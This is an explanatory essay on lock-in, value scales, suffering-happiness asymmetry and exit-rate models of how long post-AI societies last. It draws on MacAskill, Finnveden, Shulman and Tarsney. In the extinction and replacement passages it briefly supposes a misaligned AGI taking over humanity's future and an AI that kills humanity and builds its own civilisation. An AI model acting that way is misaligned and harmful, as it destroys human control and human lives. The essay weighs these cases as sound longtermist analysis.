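# How the durability of post-AI societies affects the expected value of the future

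## The question and the terms it uses

The expected value of the future is the sum of the values of all the ways the future could go, each multiplied by its probability. Estimating it requires a forecast of which kinds of society may follow advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and roughly how long each would last. Advanced AI may allow a society to keep its character for millions of years. Such a society would add far more to the total, for better or worse, than one that breaks up after a few centuries.

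Two imagined societies show how much a society's durability matters to the value of the future. In *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse, the philosopher William MacAskill describes a "common-sense utopia" with a hundred billion happy people at any time. They are free to do almost anything that harms nobody else, they bargain instead of fighting, and they allow hardly any suffering among animals or non-biological beings. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes the opposite, a "common-sense infernotopia" that uses the resources of the whole solar system to sustain a huge number of beings through very long lives of excruciating suffering.

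Suppose a forecaster gives the good society a 90% chance and the bad one 10%. Count a year of the good society as +1, a year of the bad one as −1 (which understates how bad a hellish society would be), and whatever comes afterwards as 0. If the good society lasts a thousand years and the bad one a million, the expected value is 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 1,000,000, or −99,100. Swapping the durations changes it to +899,900, with the same forecast. On these numbers, the future breaks even when the bad society lasts nine times as long as the good one, so anyone who calls the future good from the forecast alone is assuming that the bad society would last less than nine times as long.

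### Basic terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy uses the term this way and has found that most people take it to mean a much smaller change. To show how large a change it meant, it charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. These measures changed much more after the industrial revolution than after the Black Death or the two world wars. The definition is still loose, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would mean.

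The central case uses a more precise term, artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Their arguments about durable societies do not require AI that surpasses humans, and they think that AI well below human level in some areas might be enough. A post-AI society is any civilisation that exists after transformative AI, whether run by humans, AIs or both.

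MacAskill splits the expected value of the future into two factors, which are multiplied together. Surviving is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it, as a share of the best that is feasible. His illustrative figures of 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing give an expected value of 8% of the best feasible. Duration is part of Flourishing but is easy to overlook, because a figure of 10% might mean either that mediocre societies last or that excellent ones end early.

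A near-best future, or eutopia, achieves at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill place a best feasible future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. The common-sense utopia may fall far short of near-best, for instance because it is small. On some moral views, a galaxy full of flourishing lives would be billions of times better than a flourishing solar system. "Near-best" describes the future as a whole, so a society could be superb at every moment and still fail to produce a near-best future because it ended early.

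Writers use "dystopia" for at least two different things. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) describes an unrecoverable dystopia as a civilisation locked into a terrible form "with little or no value". The EA Forum's entry *Dystopia* uses the phrase "devoid of most value", which, read literally, could include even the common-sense utopia if far better futures were feasible. An infernotopia differs from both because its value is below zero. This difference matters when comparing how long societies last, because the only loss from an extra million years of a worthless society is the value of whatever better society could have existed instead, while an extra million years of an infernotopia adds a million years of harm.

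Persistence is how long a feature of society lasts once it has arisen. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) multiplies a feature's persistence by its significance, meaning its average value per unit of time, to get the feature's value. The exit rate is the probability per year that a society leaves its current state. A constant exit rate of one in a thousand gives an average stay of about a thousand years. An absorbing state has an exit rate of zero, so a society that enters one never leaves.

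One way out of a state is value drift, an unintended change over time in the goals that people, AIs or institutions pursue. Human goals shift with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments, and an AI system that has to keep learning about the world might change similarly. Finnveden and colleagues point out that drift is hard to tell apart from a proper response to new information. They suggest that one sign of drift is that a system's conclusions depend on the order in which it met the arguments, even though the system itself thinks the order shouldn't matter. Another is that a less-informed copy of the system, given a faithful summary of the newer copy's reasoning, is confident that the newer copy has broken a rule the less-informed copy never wanted broken.

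### What "lock-in" means

Most writers on this subject use "lock-in" for the moment at which some part of the future becomes fixed, but they define it differently. The everyday meaning is close to the one in Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century*, where facts such as who holds power or which ideology dominates stay in place indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. The more careful definitions disagree about whether lock-in has occurred when a ruler never ages, commands every army and police force, and could abolish the regime tomorrow but never will.

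Ord defines lock-in as key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming "almost impossible to change". This fits the ruler's subjects, who may want to escape and can't, but not the ruler, who could easily change things. Finnveden and colleagues avoid the definition for this sort of reason. To apply it, one has to say which people or machines have which options, and that is difficult when a society contains AI systems built to dislike certain changes. MacAskill similarly argues that powerful people who could change society but won't are among the central cases the term should cover.

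*AGI and Lock-in* gives an alternative definition based on uncertainty. A feature of the world is locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. These probabilities are closer to the predictions of an observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations, but still treats things like the weather as chance, than to anyone's personal guess. The ruler's regime is locked in as soon as such an observer would be confident that the ruler will not relent, regardless of who has the power to do what. Extinction also counts as lock-in, as does settlers spreading in so many directions that global coordination becomes permanently infeasible, even though each colony may keep changing.

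As its inventors concede, this definition groups a rash decision to freeze one person's current opinions with a thoughtful society that remains open to argument but is unlikely to change its mind. It is also vague, because it doesn't specify how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a fall is "significant".

MacAskill accepts the blurred edge and moves to a broader concept. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), one of the *Better Futures* essays, he asks of an event's effects whether:

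- they could easily have failed to occur had history gone differently;
- they will last, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, assuming that lifetime is long;
- they should change what we think about the value of civilisation even in the very distant future.

The ruler's rise to power fits the concept if someone else might easily have won. It would fit even if the ruler were less stubborn and might one day reflect or step down, because the rise would still have changed the odds for the far future. MacAskill's own example is whether the United States or China becomes the dominant world power after the creation of superintelligent AI that does what its makers intend. The outcome could affect how good the future is even if either country's system of government later changed beyond recognition. The concept can also include improvements such as the elimination of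 all disease, which *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) lists separately from lock-in as a "trajectory change".

Persistent path-dependence is the right concept for someone deciding what to do, because it covers events that could go either way. It is less suited to estimating how good the future will be. An inevitable tyranny would not count as persistent path-dependence, but it might last for the whole future. An event can also have lasting effects even if no society that follows it lasts long.

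A definition in terms of states is more useful for studying how long a society lasts. *Beyond Existential Risk* defines lock-in as civilisation's entry into a state that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave, or into that state's basin of attraction, the set of conditions from which society tends towards it. MacAskill had earlier raised a problem with such definitions. A loose description of a state counts a common-sense utopia that lasts for thousands of years as locked in, which seems wrong, while a tight one excludes a society that cycles forever between boom and bust. Exit rates have the same problem, because they are meaningless until we specify how much a society can change before it counts as a different one. The word "lock-in" has nevertheless remained in use. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post from a lock-in researcher, keeps it for brevity while granting that MacAskill's term might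 be more precise.

### Five views of the long-run future

How much any of this matters depends on what one expects to happen over millions of years. *AGI and Lock-in* lists five possibilities.

It may be almost certain that humanity will go extinct within the next million years. If so, no human society can last longer than that, which limits how much the durations of good and bad societies can differ. Natural disasters alone would not make extinction so likely. Ord puts the risk that they permanently destroy humanity or its civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 this century. If that risk stayed the same for a million years, there would be a 37% chance of avoiding such a disaster. The rest of the extinction risk would have to come from war or technology. MacAskill expects that an AI that killed off humanity would probably go on building a civilisation of its own, and the value and duration of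 that civilisation would then count towards the expected value of the future.

On the Darwinian view, intelligent life spreads through the stars and evolves rapidly towards maximal reproductive fitness. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen, and gives the rise of agriculture as a past example of such a change. If the Darwinian view is right, any society designed by its members lasts only until competitors wear it away, and most of the future's value depends on what the winners are like. Assadi thinks a world government, strong multilateral coordination or a strong advantage for defenders could in principle stop this process, so a good society might last if it secured one of these in time.

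People who expect moral convergence believe that reflection will reliably lead intelligent life to a particular higher goal, such as the happiness of all creatures. On this view, a bad society only delays a good future. If a million years of tyranny came before a trillion good years, the tyranny would take up about a millionth of the total time. This optimism fails if a bad society can last by preventing the reflection that would end it. *Beyond Existential Risk* raises this possibility, suggesting that a dictator might choose never to hear the arguments that could change his mind.

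Perhaps, instead, nobody will ever be able to predict what intelligent beings will choose to do over the following thousand years. Although no society would last forever, it would still matter how long good ones survived relative to bad ones. If good societies lasted three thousand years on average and bad ones a thousand, and each gave way to the other, history would be good three quarters of the time. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that these changes can continue forever. If society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. At 1 in 100,000 per year, the chance of having avoided it after a million years is about 1 in 22,000. The argument depends on stable states existing and on the yearly chance not shrinking towards zero.

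Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could hold many features of society steady for millions or trillions of years, mainly through institutions whose AI staff stay loyal to a fixed set of goals. These features could take many different forms depending on what happens early on. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because a society willing to stagnate completely could manage that. Leaving alien civilisations aside, they think it more likely than not that a society stable for a trillion years is possible, and they suggest at least 20% as a cautious figure. They claim only that such stability is feasible, and they allow that extinction, Darwinian competition or moral convergence might still be the probable outcome.

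If many stable forms of society are possible, all the cases in the opening example could arise. When good and bad societies would both be permanent, duration favors neither, and the expected value of the future depends on which is likely to arise. But even a small chance of a permanent society may outweigh everything else if only one kind can be made permanent.

Estimating the expected value of the future requires setting a zero point and a scale, including duration in the calculation, and judging how long good and bad societies would last. The chance that each arises depends on what people want, whether reflection and bargaining improve what they choose, and how something terrible could become lasting. The final step is to combine the numbers and check how much the answer changes when they vary.

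## Choosing a zero point and a scale of value

The example of the two imagined societies scored a good year as +1 and a bad year as −1. Suppose a forecaster scores them as 2 and 0 instead. In the version where the bad society lasts longer, the expected value then rises from −99,100 to 0.9 × 2 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 0 × 1,000,000, or +1,800. The probabilities and durations have not changed. The forecaster has added one point to every year in which a society exists but left the empty years afterwards at 0, so a year of the bad society now counts as no worse than an empty year.

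Anyone who asks whether the future is good on balance must specify a zero point to compare it with. They also need a unit of value to weigh a small chance of something terrible against a large chance of something pleasant.

### Measuring value with gambles

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, give extinction a value of 0 and a best feasible future a value of 1, and use gambles to place other futures on the scale. If a future F is at least as good as extinction, its value is the probability p at which getting F for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with chance p of a best feasible future and chance 1 − p of extinction. On this scale, a near-best future is more than twice as good as some other future if a 50–50 gamble between the near-best future and near-term extinction is better than getting the other future for certain.

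The same method gives values below zero. The value of a future W that is worse than extinction depends on the probability p at which a gamble between the best feasible future (chance p) and W (chance 1 − p) is as good as extinction. Then p × 1 + (1 − p) × v(W) = 0, so v(W) = −p/(1 − p). Someone who is indifferent at p = 50% values W at −1, and someone who is indifferent at p = 99% values it at −99.

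A moral view fits on such a scale only if it can rank any two gambles and its rankings obey the standard axioms of expected utility theory. One of these, continuity, requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. A person who believes that no amount of happiness can outweigh a lifetime of torture violates continuity, because no chance of the best future short of certainty would make up for the remaining chance of torture. No finite number can then represent the bad outcome. A view that rejects consequentialism can still fit on the scale, because someone can hope for the result of a gamble and still think it wrong to take that gamble on other people's behalf.

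Choosing a zero point for whole futures also does not settle the zero point for individual lives. On the total view in population ethics, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, any life with positive wellbeing makes the world better. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only if its wellbeing exceeds some positive threshold, and subtracts value if it falls below. A future full of happy but very short-lived digital minds would be good on the total view and could be worse than extinction on a critical-level view, even if everyone agreed about what those minds feel.

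### What extinction is worth

Moorhouse and MacAskill assign zero value to a future in which humans die out and no morally valuable successor takes their place. Human extinction might not lead to such a future. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks there is a more than 50% chance that another species would rebuild civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before Earth becomes uninhabitable. Even if all life on Earth ended, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos.

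If both chances are 50%, there is a 25% chance that the region stays empty. If the replacements would also be as good as humanity on average, preventing human extinction has only a quarter of the value it would have if nobody came after us. This matches the 75% cut MacAskill offers as an illustration. His odds for another species may be too high, since he grants that the most likely ways for intelligent life here to end would also threaten the planet's long-term habitability.

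The value of preventing extinction depends heavily on how good humanity's replacements would be. Count the expected value of humanity's own future as 1 and that of a replacement as r. With a 75% chance of replacement, preventing extinction is worth 1 − 0.75r. If replacements are half as good as humanity, this is 0.625. If they are as bad as humanity is good, it is 1.75, which is more than saving humanity would be worth in an otherwise empty universe. If they are a third better than humanity, it is zero.

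Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The Expected Value of Extinction Risk Reduction Is Positive*, suggest that animals, aliens or an uncontrolled AI might well use space worse than humanity's descendants would. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* instead takes seriously the possibility that they would do about as well. It sets out two hypotheses: that space-faring civilisations will claim most resources whether or not humanity produces one, and that a human one would produce about as much value as the others. Both are needed to justify a large cut in the estimated value of reducing extinction risk, and evidence that the universe is crowded does not support the second.

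Replacement also separates extinction from takeover by a misaligned AGI, two disasters that are often both called "existential catastrophe". *Alien colonization of Earth's impact* uses figures from Finnveden that imply aliens would eventually take about 70% of the space humanity would otherwise have settled. If aliens are as good as humans and a misaligned AGI's civilisation is worth nothing, extinction loses only the value of the 30% that stays empty, while the AGI takes all the space and so all the value is lost. Preventing the AGI is then about three times as valuable as preventing extinction.

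Earth without humans isn't necessarily neutral either. *Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction* argues that the value of preventing human extinction depends on how the extinction would happen, and that the end of all life on Earth could be positive on some views, for instance if wild animals' lives contain more suffering than happiness. Assessors can still use zero for a region that stays empty of anything that matters, but they then have to estimate the value of human extinction as they would for any other outcome.

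### Whether near-best futures are easy to reach

Even with both ends of the scale fixed, people disagree about where to place a merely wonderful future. The usual test case is the common-sense utopia. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), an online summary by MacAskill and Moorhouse, compares a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 10% chance of a truly best-case future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. Their intuitions strongly favour the guaranteed utopia, which would place it above 0.1 on the scale, but they conclude that this intuition is mistaken.

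One reason is scale, since on a linear view twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the feasible value. A society that used all of those galaxies could still fall far short, because the best uses of resources may be far better than nearly all others. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a survey in which more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The survey is weak evidence about minds nobody has built yet, but the argument requires only a reasonable chance that the best uses are far better than the rest.

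On a linear view, even a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. People who can't accept that often suppose that value has a ceiling. *Beyond Existential Risk* writes one such theory as V = f(total wellbeing), where f always rises but never passes an upper limit, like tanh, which approaches 1. If the common-sense utopia supplies one unit of wellbeing, tanh gives it a value of 0.76. Three units give 0.995, and any further wellbeing can add less than 0.005. Near-best futures then look easy to reach, and Moorhouse and MacAskill call such views "easygoing". They call a view "fussy" if only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best.

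They argue that most views with a ceiling are fussy. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains a vast number of other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch, so the view is linear in practice. A view avoids this only if its ceiling applies to the difference humanity makes. But on such a view, one option can be better than another even though it gives the universe a lower chance of reaching some levels of value and a higher chance of reaching none.

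How the view combines goods and bads matters too. It can apply the bounded function to each separately and add the results, f(g) + h(b), or subtract bads from goods first, f(g − b). Suppose it treats them separately and symmetrically, and the common-sense utopia gets halfway to the ceiling. A civilisation around all 10²² reachable stars would then lose half of the achievable value if it put one part in 10²² of its resources to bad use, because that amounts to a whole star system of bads. The same share of today's global wealth would be a few millionths of a cent.

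Subtracting first is more forgiving, but it lets a tiny change greatly alter a future's value. Suppose a million galaxies of horror exactly offset the good in many other galaxies, leaving a future no better than extinction. Adding a common-sense utopia around one star would make it a mostly great future. A commenter on the online summary proposed multiplying average wellbeing by a capped function of population size, which avoids the jump. MacAskill replied that near-term extinction would then probably have a very positive expected value, since bad futures would have no matching cap.

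These objections show that an easygoing view is hard to accept, but not that it is harder to accept than the 0.001% gamble. A reader who finds that gamble absurd has some reason to keep a ceiling on value despite its oddities.

### Value as a product of factors

A future can also fall short because of a single flaw. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a world of happy and free clones, which might lose much of its value for lack of diversity. They suggest that value may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. A society that scores 0.5 on each of five factors would then have a value of 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. One very low score can have a similar effect. Scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is about 0.02.

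In their model, each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others, so the average future scores 1/2 to the power of the number of factors. With five factors, that is again about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile scores only about 0.48, so the average future achieves about 6.5% of that value.

The result is very sensitive to the number of factors. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* describes a scenario with hundreds of factors in which the average future is worth 10⁻²⁰ of a near-best one, but about 66 factors would be enough to produce that average. Whether the factors are independent matters almost as much. If five factors always rose and fell together, the average would be about 17%, more than five times higher. Some correlation seems likely, because a society that reasons well about one moral question probably reasons well about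 others.

Shulman raised a related problem in the comments on the MacAskill and Moorhouse summary. If value is extremely fragile, the future will be a near-total failure whatever anyone does, so the possible worlds in which things reliably go right contain most of the value. For example, a forecaster who gives equal odds to an average value of 10⁻²⁰ and an average value of 0.5 gets an expected value of 0.25, nearly all from the second. MacAskill accepted the argument where things go right because future people find the best values and act on them. He rejected it where things go right only because a different moral theory has a lower standard for success, since "1" may not represent the same amount of value on both theories.

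The product model also can't go below zero, so it can describe how a good future falls short but not how a future becomes worse than extinction. Allowing negative factors wouldn't help, because two of them would multiply to a positive number.

### How bad the worst futures are

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that the worst possible world is much worse than the best possible world is good. In later draft work on moral uncertainty, he estimates that bads such as suffering deserve about 4 to 10 times the weight of goods such as happiness. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate a wider range, in which the worst feasible future is worth −1 on some views and −10,000 on another. The table applies these numbers to a simplified forecast in which the future is either the best feasible one, worth 1, or the worst. The rows for −4 and −10 assume that the worst future contains as much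 suffering as the best contains happiness.

| Value of the worst future | Expected value at 90% best, 10% worst | Expected value at 99% best, 1% worst |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.8 | +0.98 |
| −4 | +0.5 | +0.95 |
| −10 | −0.1 | +0.89 |
| −10,000 | −999.1 | −99.01 |

If the best future has a 90% chance and the worst a 10% chance, the expected value changes sign when the worst is weighted 9 times as heavily as the best, which is within MacAskill's range. If the worst future is valued at −10,000 and the best at 1, the best would have to be ten thousand times as likely as the worst for the expected value to be zero.

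Part of the case for an asymmetry between happiness and suffering comes from what people would accept for themselves. *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* observes that most of us would not accept torture in exchange for any joyful event of the same length. Shulman's explanation is that natural selection made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures because a deadly injury reduces an animal's reproductive success far more than a single act of sex increases it. People who design minds need not copy that imbalance.

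*Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (Shulman, 2012) uses "hedonium" for computing hardware that produces the most pleasure per unit of energy, and "dolorium" for its counterpart for pain. By default, Shulman expects the two to be equally efficient, because pleasure and pain make similar demands on memory, decision-making and conscious reflection. If so, someone who gives pleasure and pain equal weight needs to expect only somewhat more hedonium than dolorium for the total value to be positive. For someone who gives pain four times the weight, a civilisation with four times as much hedonium as dolorium has a total value of zero.

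The commenter Gwern objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so sustaining pleasure might take more order and energy than sustaining pain. Shulman answered that evolution tied pain to bodily damage in animals, and that artificial minds don't need the same link. This seems right for minds whose feelings don't depend on the state of the world. Gwern's point is stronger for minds that feel pleasure only when the world really is as they want it, because arranging the world takes energy.

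Knutsson (2017) doubts that the comparison means anything yet. He points out that nobody could say whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient without knowing what counts as one unit of each. Researchers sometimes define a unit of pleasure or pain as the smallest difference a subject can notice, but a machine that maximised such differences might not seem to suffer especially badly. He adds that even if pleasure and pain took equal energy to run, hardware for pain might still be cheaper or easier to build, or harder. Shulman's symmetry is therefore a reasonable starting guess, but no measurements support it.

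Some suffering-focused writers deny that the positive and negative sides of the scale mirror each other. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* describes a view on which people mainly seek relief from needs and desires, so a perfectly content state may be as good as experience gets, with no positive counterpart to extreme suffering. Vinding's *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* (2022) argues that someone can think more happiness is good and still deny that it outweighs intense suffering. If no happiness outweighs extreme suffering, any realistic chance of such suffering makes the future worse than an empty one, however likely and long-lasting the good societies are.

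Uncertainty among these views doesn't by itself produce a moderate answer. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who divides their credence equally among three theories that value the worst future at −1, −1 and −10,000. If the gap between extinction and the best future is treated as the same size on all three, the average is −3,334, almost entirely because of the third theory. But treating the gaps as equal is only a convention, and they give a reason to distrust it. In the 1920s, astronomers began to learn that the universe within reach was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this convention, someone who learned this would have had to reduce the weight of an unbounded theory by a similar factor, merely because more was at stake according to that theory.

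They then compare a safe option, which most likely leads to the common-sense utopia, with a riskier one that has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. With the common gap, the risky option is far worse than extinction. Rescaling each theory by how widely its values vary across possible futures makes the safe option slightly better than the risky one. Matching the theories in pairs on the cases where they seem to agree makes the risky option much better.

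The choice of scale can also change how much duration is worth. Suppose the good society (90% likely) and the bad society (10% likely) from the opening example both last a million years. If every year counts equally, the expected value is +800,000. If only the first thousand good years add value but every bad year still counts in full, the expected value falls to −99,100, the same as when the good society collapsed after a thousand years.

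## Including duration in an expected-value calculation

The calculations so far have used a fixed lifespan for each society, such as a thousand years or a million. A forecaster is more likely to have a view about the chance that a society will collapse, reform or fall to a rival in a given year. This chance, called the exit rate, is enough to calculate the society's expected duration. With a rule for what follows each exit, it can also be used to calculate the share of the future that is good.

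### From exit rates to durations

Suppose a society has the same chance r of ending each year, however old it is, and let D be its expected duration in years. The society lasts through the current year, and with probability 1 − r it survives into the next, when its expected remaining duration is again D. So D = 1 + (1 − r)D, which simplifies to D = 1/r.

Societies with the same exit rate would have very different lifespans. If the exit rate is r per year, the chance of lasting at least t years is (1 − r)^t, which is very close to e^(−rt) when r is small. At a rate of one in a thousand per year, half of all societies end within about 693 years, and about 5% last longer than 3,000.

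If a society has exit rate r and every year is worth v, its expected total value is v/r, which is the product of significance and persistence that MacAskill and colleagues use. If a forecast includes a good society (probability P, exit rate a, value +1 a year) and a bad one (probability 1 − P, exit rate c, value −1 a year), the expected value is P/a − (1 − P)/c. This is positive only if the odds on the good society, P/(1 − P), are greater than a/c. For example, if the good society's exit rate is ten times the bad one's, the good society must be more than ten times as likely as the bad one for the expected value to be positive.

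This formula assigns no value to anything after the first society ends. That makes sense if the society ends in extinction, but a society that ends in revolution or reform has a successor, whose value also counts.

### Good and bad societies that replace each other

In the simplest model with successors, a good society turns into a bad one at rate a, and a bad society turns into a good one at rate c. In the long run, the two changes are equally likely to happen in a given year. If g is the long-run probability that society is good, then g × a = (1 − g) × c, so g = c/(a + c). With a = 1/1,000 per year and c = 1/10,000 per year, g is 1/11, or about 9%. On average, 1,000 good years alternate with 10,000 bad ones, which gives the same answer.

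Good societies' long-run share of time is 9% whichever society comes first. A good start rather than a bad one raises the probability that society is good t years later by e^(−(a + c)t). In this example, that advantage halves every 630 years and is less than half a percentage point after 5,000 years. Summed over all time, a good start adds 1/(a + c), or 909, good years. Making good societies twice as durable would add far more, because it would raise their long-run share from 9% to 17%, or about 76,000 extra good years in every million.

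This arithmetic underlies a common objection to trying to improve the far future, that the effects of anything done now will "wash out". In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, published by the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill replies that past upheaval is weak evidence that upheaval will never end. A roulette ball, for example, moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but then settles in one slot. In terms of the model, he denies that a and c will stay as high as they have been.

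### Absorbing states

If c falls to zero, the bad society becomes an absorbing state, and the long-run share of good years is zero however durable the good society is. Over a finite future, the share depends on how likely the good society is to turn into the bad one each year. If that chance is one in a million, the good society lasts a million years on average. That is only 0.1% of a billion-year future, and the permanent bad society fills the rest. For good years to make up half of the billion in expectation, the chance could be no higher than about 1.6 in a billion a year. If only the good society is permanent, the same numbers apply in reverse, so a bad society that lasts a million years would take up only 0.1% of the billion.

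Good and bad societies might both be permanent. Suppose an open society, one that has not yet settled into either, enters a permanent good state at rate x per year and a permanent bad one at rate y. Whenever it settles, the odds of a good outcome are x to y, and the average wait is 1/(x + y) years. If x is 3 in 10,000 and y is 1 in 10,000, there is a 75% chance of a good outcome after an average of 2,500 years. Halving both rates doubles the wait but leaves the odds at three to one. So postponing lock-in improves the odds of a good permanent outcome only if the delay also raises the ratio of x to y, for instance because people learn what to avoid.

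*AGI and Lock-in* argues that society will eventually enter some stable state. The argument holds for any fixed yearly chance of lock-in above zero, because a lower chance only delays the result. If the chance falls over time, lock-in is certain only if the yearly chances add up to infinity. Suppose the chance is 1 in 1,000 in the first year, 1 in 1,001 in the next, and so on. The total grows without limit, so society eventually locks in, although about one such society in a thousand would still not be locked in after a million years. If the chance instead starts at 1 in 1,000 and halves every thousand years, the total never exceeds about 1.44, and society has about a 24% chance of never locking in.

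The paper's answer is that if many stable states are reachable today and all of them later become permanently very unlikely, something must have made them so, and society has then stabilised itself at least minimally. A lasting ban on anyone seizing permanent power would be an example. This answer is convincing, but it makes the conclusion weaker than it first sounds. It is nearly certain only that some features of society will eventually stabilise, and a society that stabilises only its own openness may go on changing in every other respect.

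Lock-in can also happen gradually rather than on a particular date. MacAskill describes a world government that secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The government would need to complete 17 stages to last a million years. If each stage has a 90% chance of success, it has a 17% chance of completing them all. If its risk of failure instead stayed at 10% per decade, its chance of lasting a million years would be 0.9 to the power of 100,000, which is effectively zero.

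Only physical limits bound the expected duration in this example, because each stage is twice as long as the one before and 90% as likely to be completed. Any success rate above 50% has the same effect. *AGI and Lock-in* gives practical reasons to expect this kind of gradual entrenchment. A group in power would not need all the resources and technology for permanent stability at the start, nor would it have to decide immediately what to preserve.

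### When the exit rate is uncertain

Nobody knows the exit rate of a society that does not exist yet. If a forecaster gives a 90% chance that it is 1 in 1,000 per year and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 1,000,000, the expected duration is 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,000,000, or 100,900 years. The durable case contributes 99% of that. Averaging the two rates first and then taking 1/r would wrongly give only 1,111 years, because the average rate is about 0.0009.

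The forecaster should also update as the society ages. A society with the higher exit rate has only a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years, so one that has lasted that long is almost certainly the durable kind. The forecaster's estimate of the exit rate would by then have fallen from about 1 in 1,100 to about 1 in 700,000. The philosopher Christian Tarsney makes the general point in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that a constant but unknown rate works in practice like one that declines with time.

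*Extinction risk and longtermism* considers two published estimates of the yearly risk of extinction, one of 0.1% and another at least ten times lower. Someone who finds them equally credible should average the durations they imply, which gives an effective risk much closer to the lower estimate. If the lower estimate is 0.01%, the durations are 1,000 and 10,000 years. Their average is 5,500 years, which corresponds to a risk of about 0.018% a year.

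A commenter in *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, an online discussion of models of extinction risk, represents near-total ignorance by assuming that the risk per century is constant and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance of extinction is then 1/2 in the first century, 1/3 in the second for a civilisation that survived the first, and 1/(n + 1) in the nth for one that survived all the earlier centuries. The chance of surviving at least n centuries is also 1/(n + 1), so about 1 in 10,000 such civilisations would last a million years.

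These survival chances shrink so slowly that their sum, the expected duration, is infinite. Another commenter explains how this can happen even though the expected duration is finite for every possible rate r. The duration, 1/r, grows without limit as r approaches zero, so the average can be infinite if rates near zero are probable enough. The infinity matters little if physics ends everything after a trillion years, because the expected duration under the commenter's assumptions is then only about 23 centuries. It would matter much more if civilisation kept growing, because the last stretch before the physical limit would contain most of the value.

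Uncertainty lengthens the expected duration of bad societies in the same way. Suppose good and bad societies both usually have an exit rate of 1 in 1,000 per year, but a good one has a 10% chance of a rate of 1 in 1,000,000 and a bad one has only a 1% chance. The good society's expected duration is then about nine times the bad one's (100,900 years against 10,990). Comparing their typical lifespans would miss this difference, because in most cases the two would last equally long.

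### Tarsney's model

Tarsney built his model to test longtermism, the view that what people should do depends mainly on how their actions affect the far future. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Spending it on public-health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. Spending it on research into preventing pandemics, for example, would slightly raise the chance that an intelligent civilisation still exists in a thousand years.

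He deliberately sets that increase, p, very low. He assumes that humanity could raise its chances of survival by at least one percentage point if it devoted all its labour to that goal for a thousand years. The grant pays for two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

Later events can cancel the difference the grant makes. Civilisation might destroy itself in a war anyway. If humanity had died out, another species or visitors from elsewhere might have built a civilisation in its place. Tarsney calls these "exogenous nullifying events". "Exogenous" means only that the choice between the two grants does not affect their probability, so a civilisation's own wars qualify. If r is the combined yearly rate of such events, the difference lasts until at least time t with probability e^(−rt). This is the same decay as in the model of alternating societies, with r replacing a + c.

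In the steady-state version, humanity stays on Earth and produces as much value each year as it does today, which Tarsney puts at 6 billion years of healthy life. The expected value of the research grant is then p × 6 billion / r. Each year the difference lasts adds 0.00012 years of healthy life to this expected value, so the difference has to last about 83 million years on average to match the public-health grant, which corresponds to an r of about 0.000000012 a year.

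In the cubic-growth version, humanity starts to settle other stars a thousand years from now and expands in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. The volume it occupies grows with the cube of time, and Tarsney assumes each star supports 300 million people on average. The research grant now has the higher expected value if r is below about 0.000135 a year, so the difference has to last only about 7,400 years on average. The table gives Tarsney's estimates of the research grant's value as a multiple of the public-health grant's.

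| Yearly rate of nullifying events | Steady state | Cubic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
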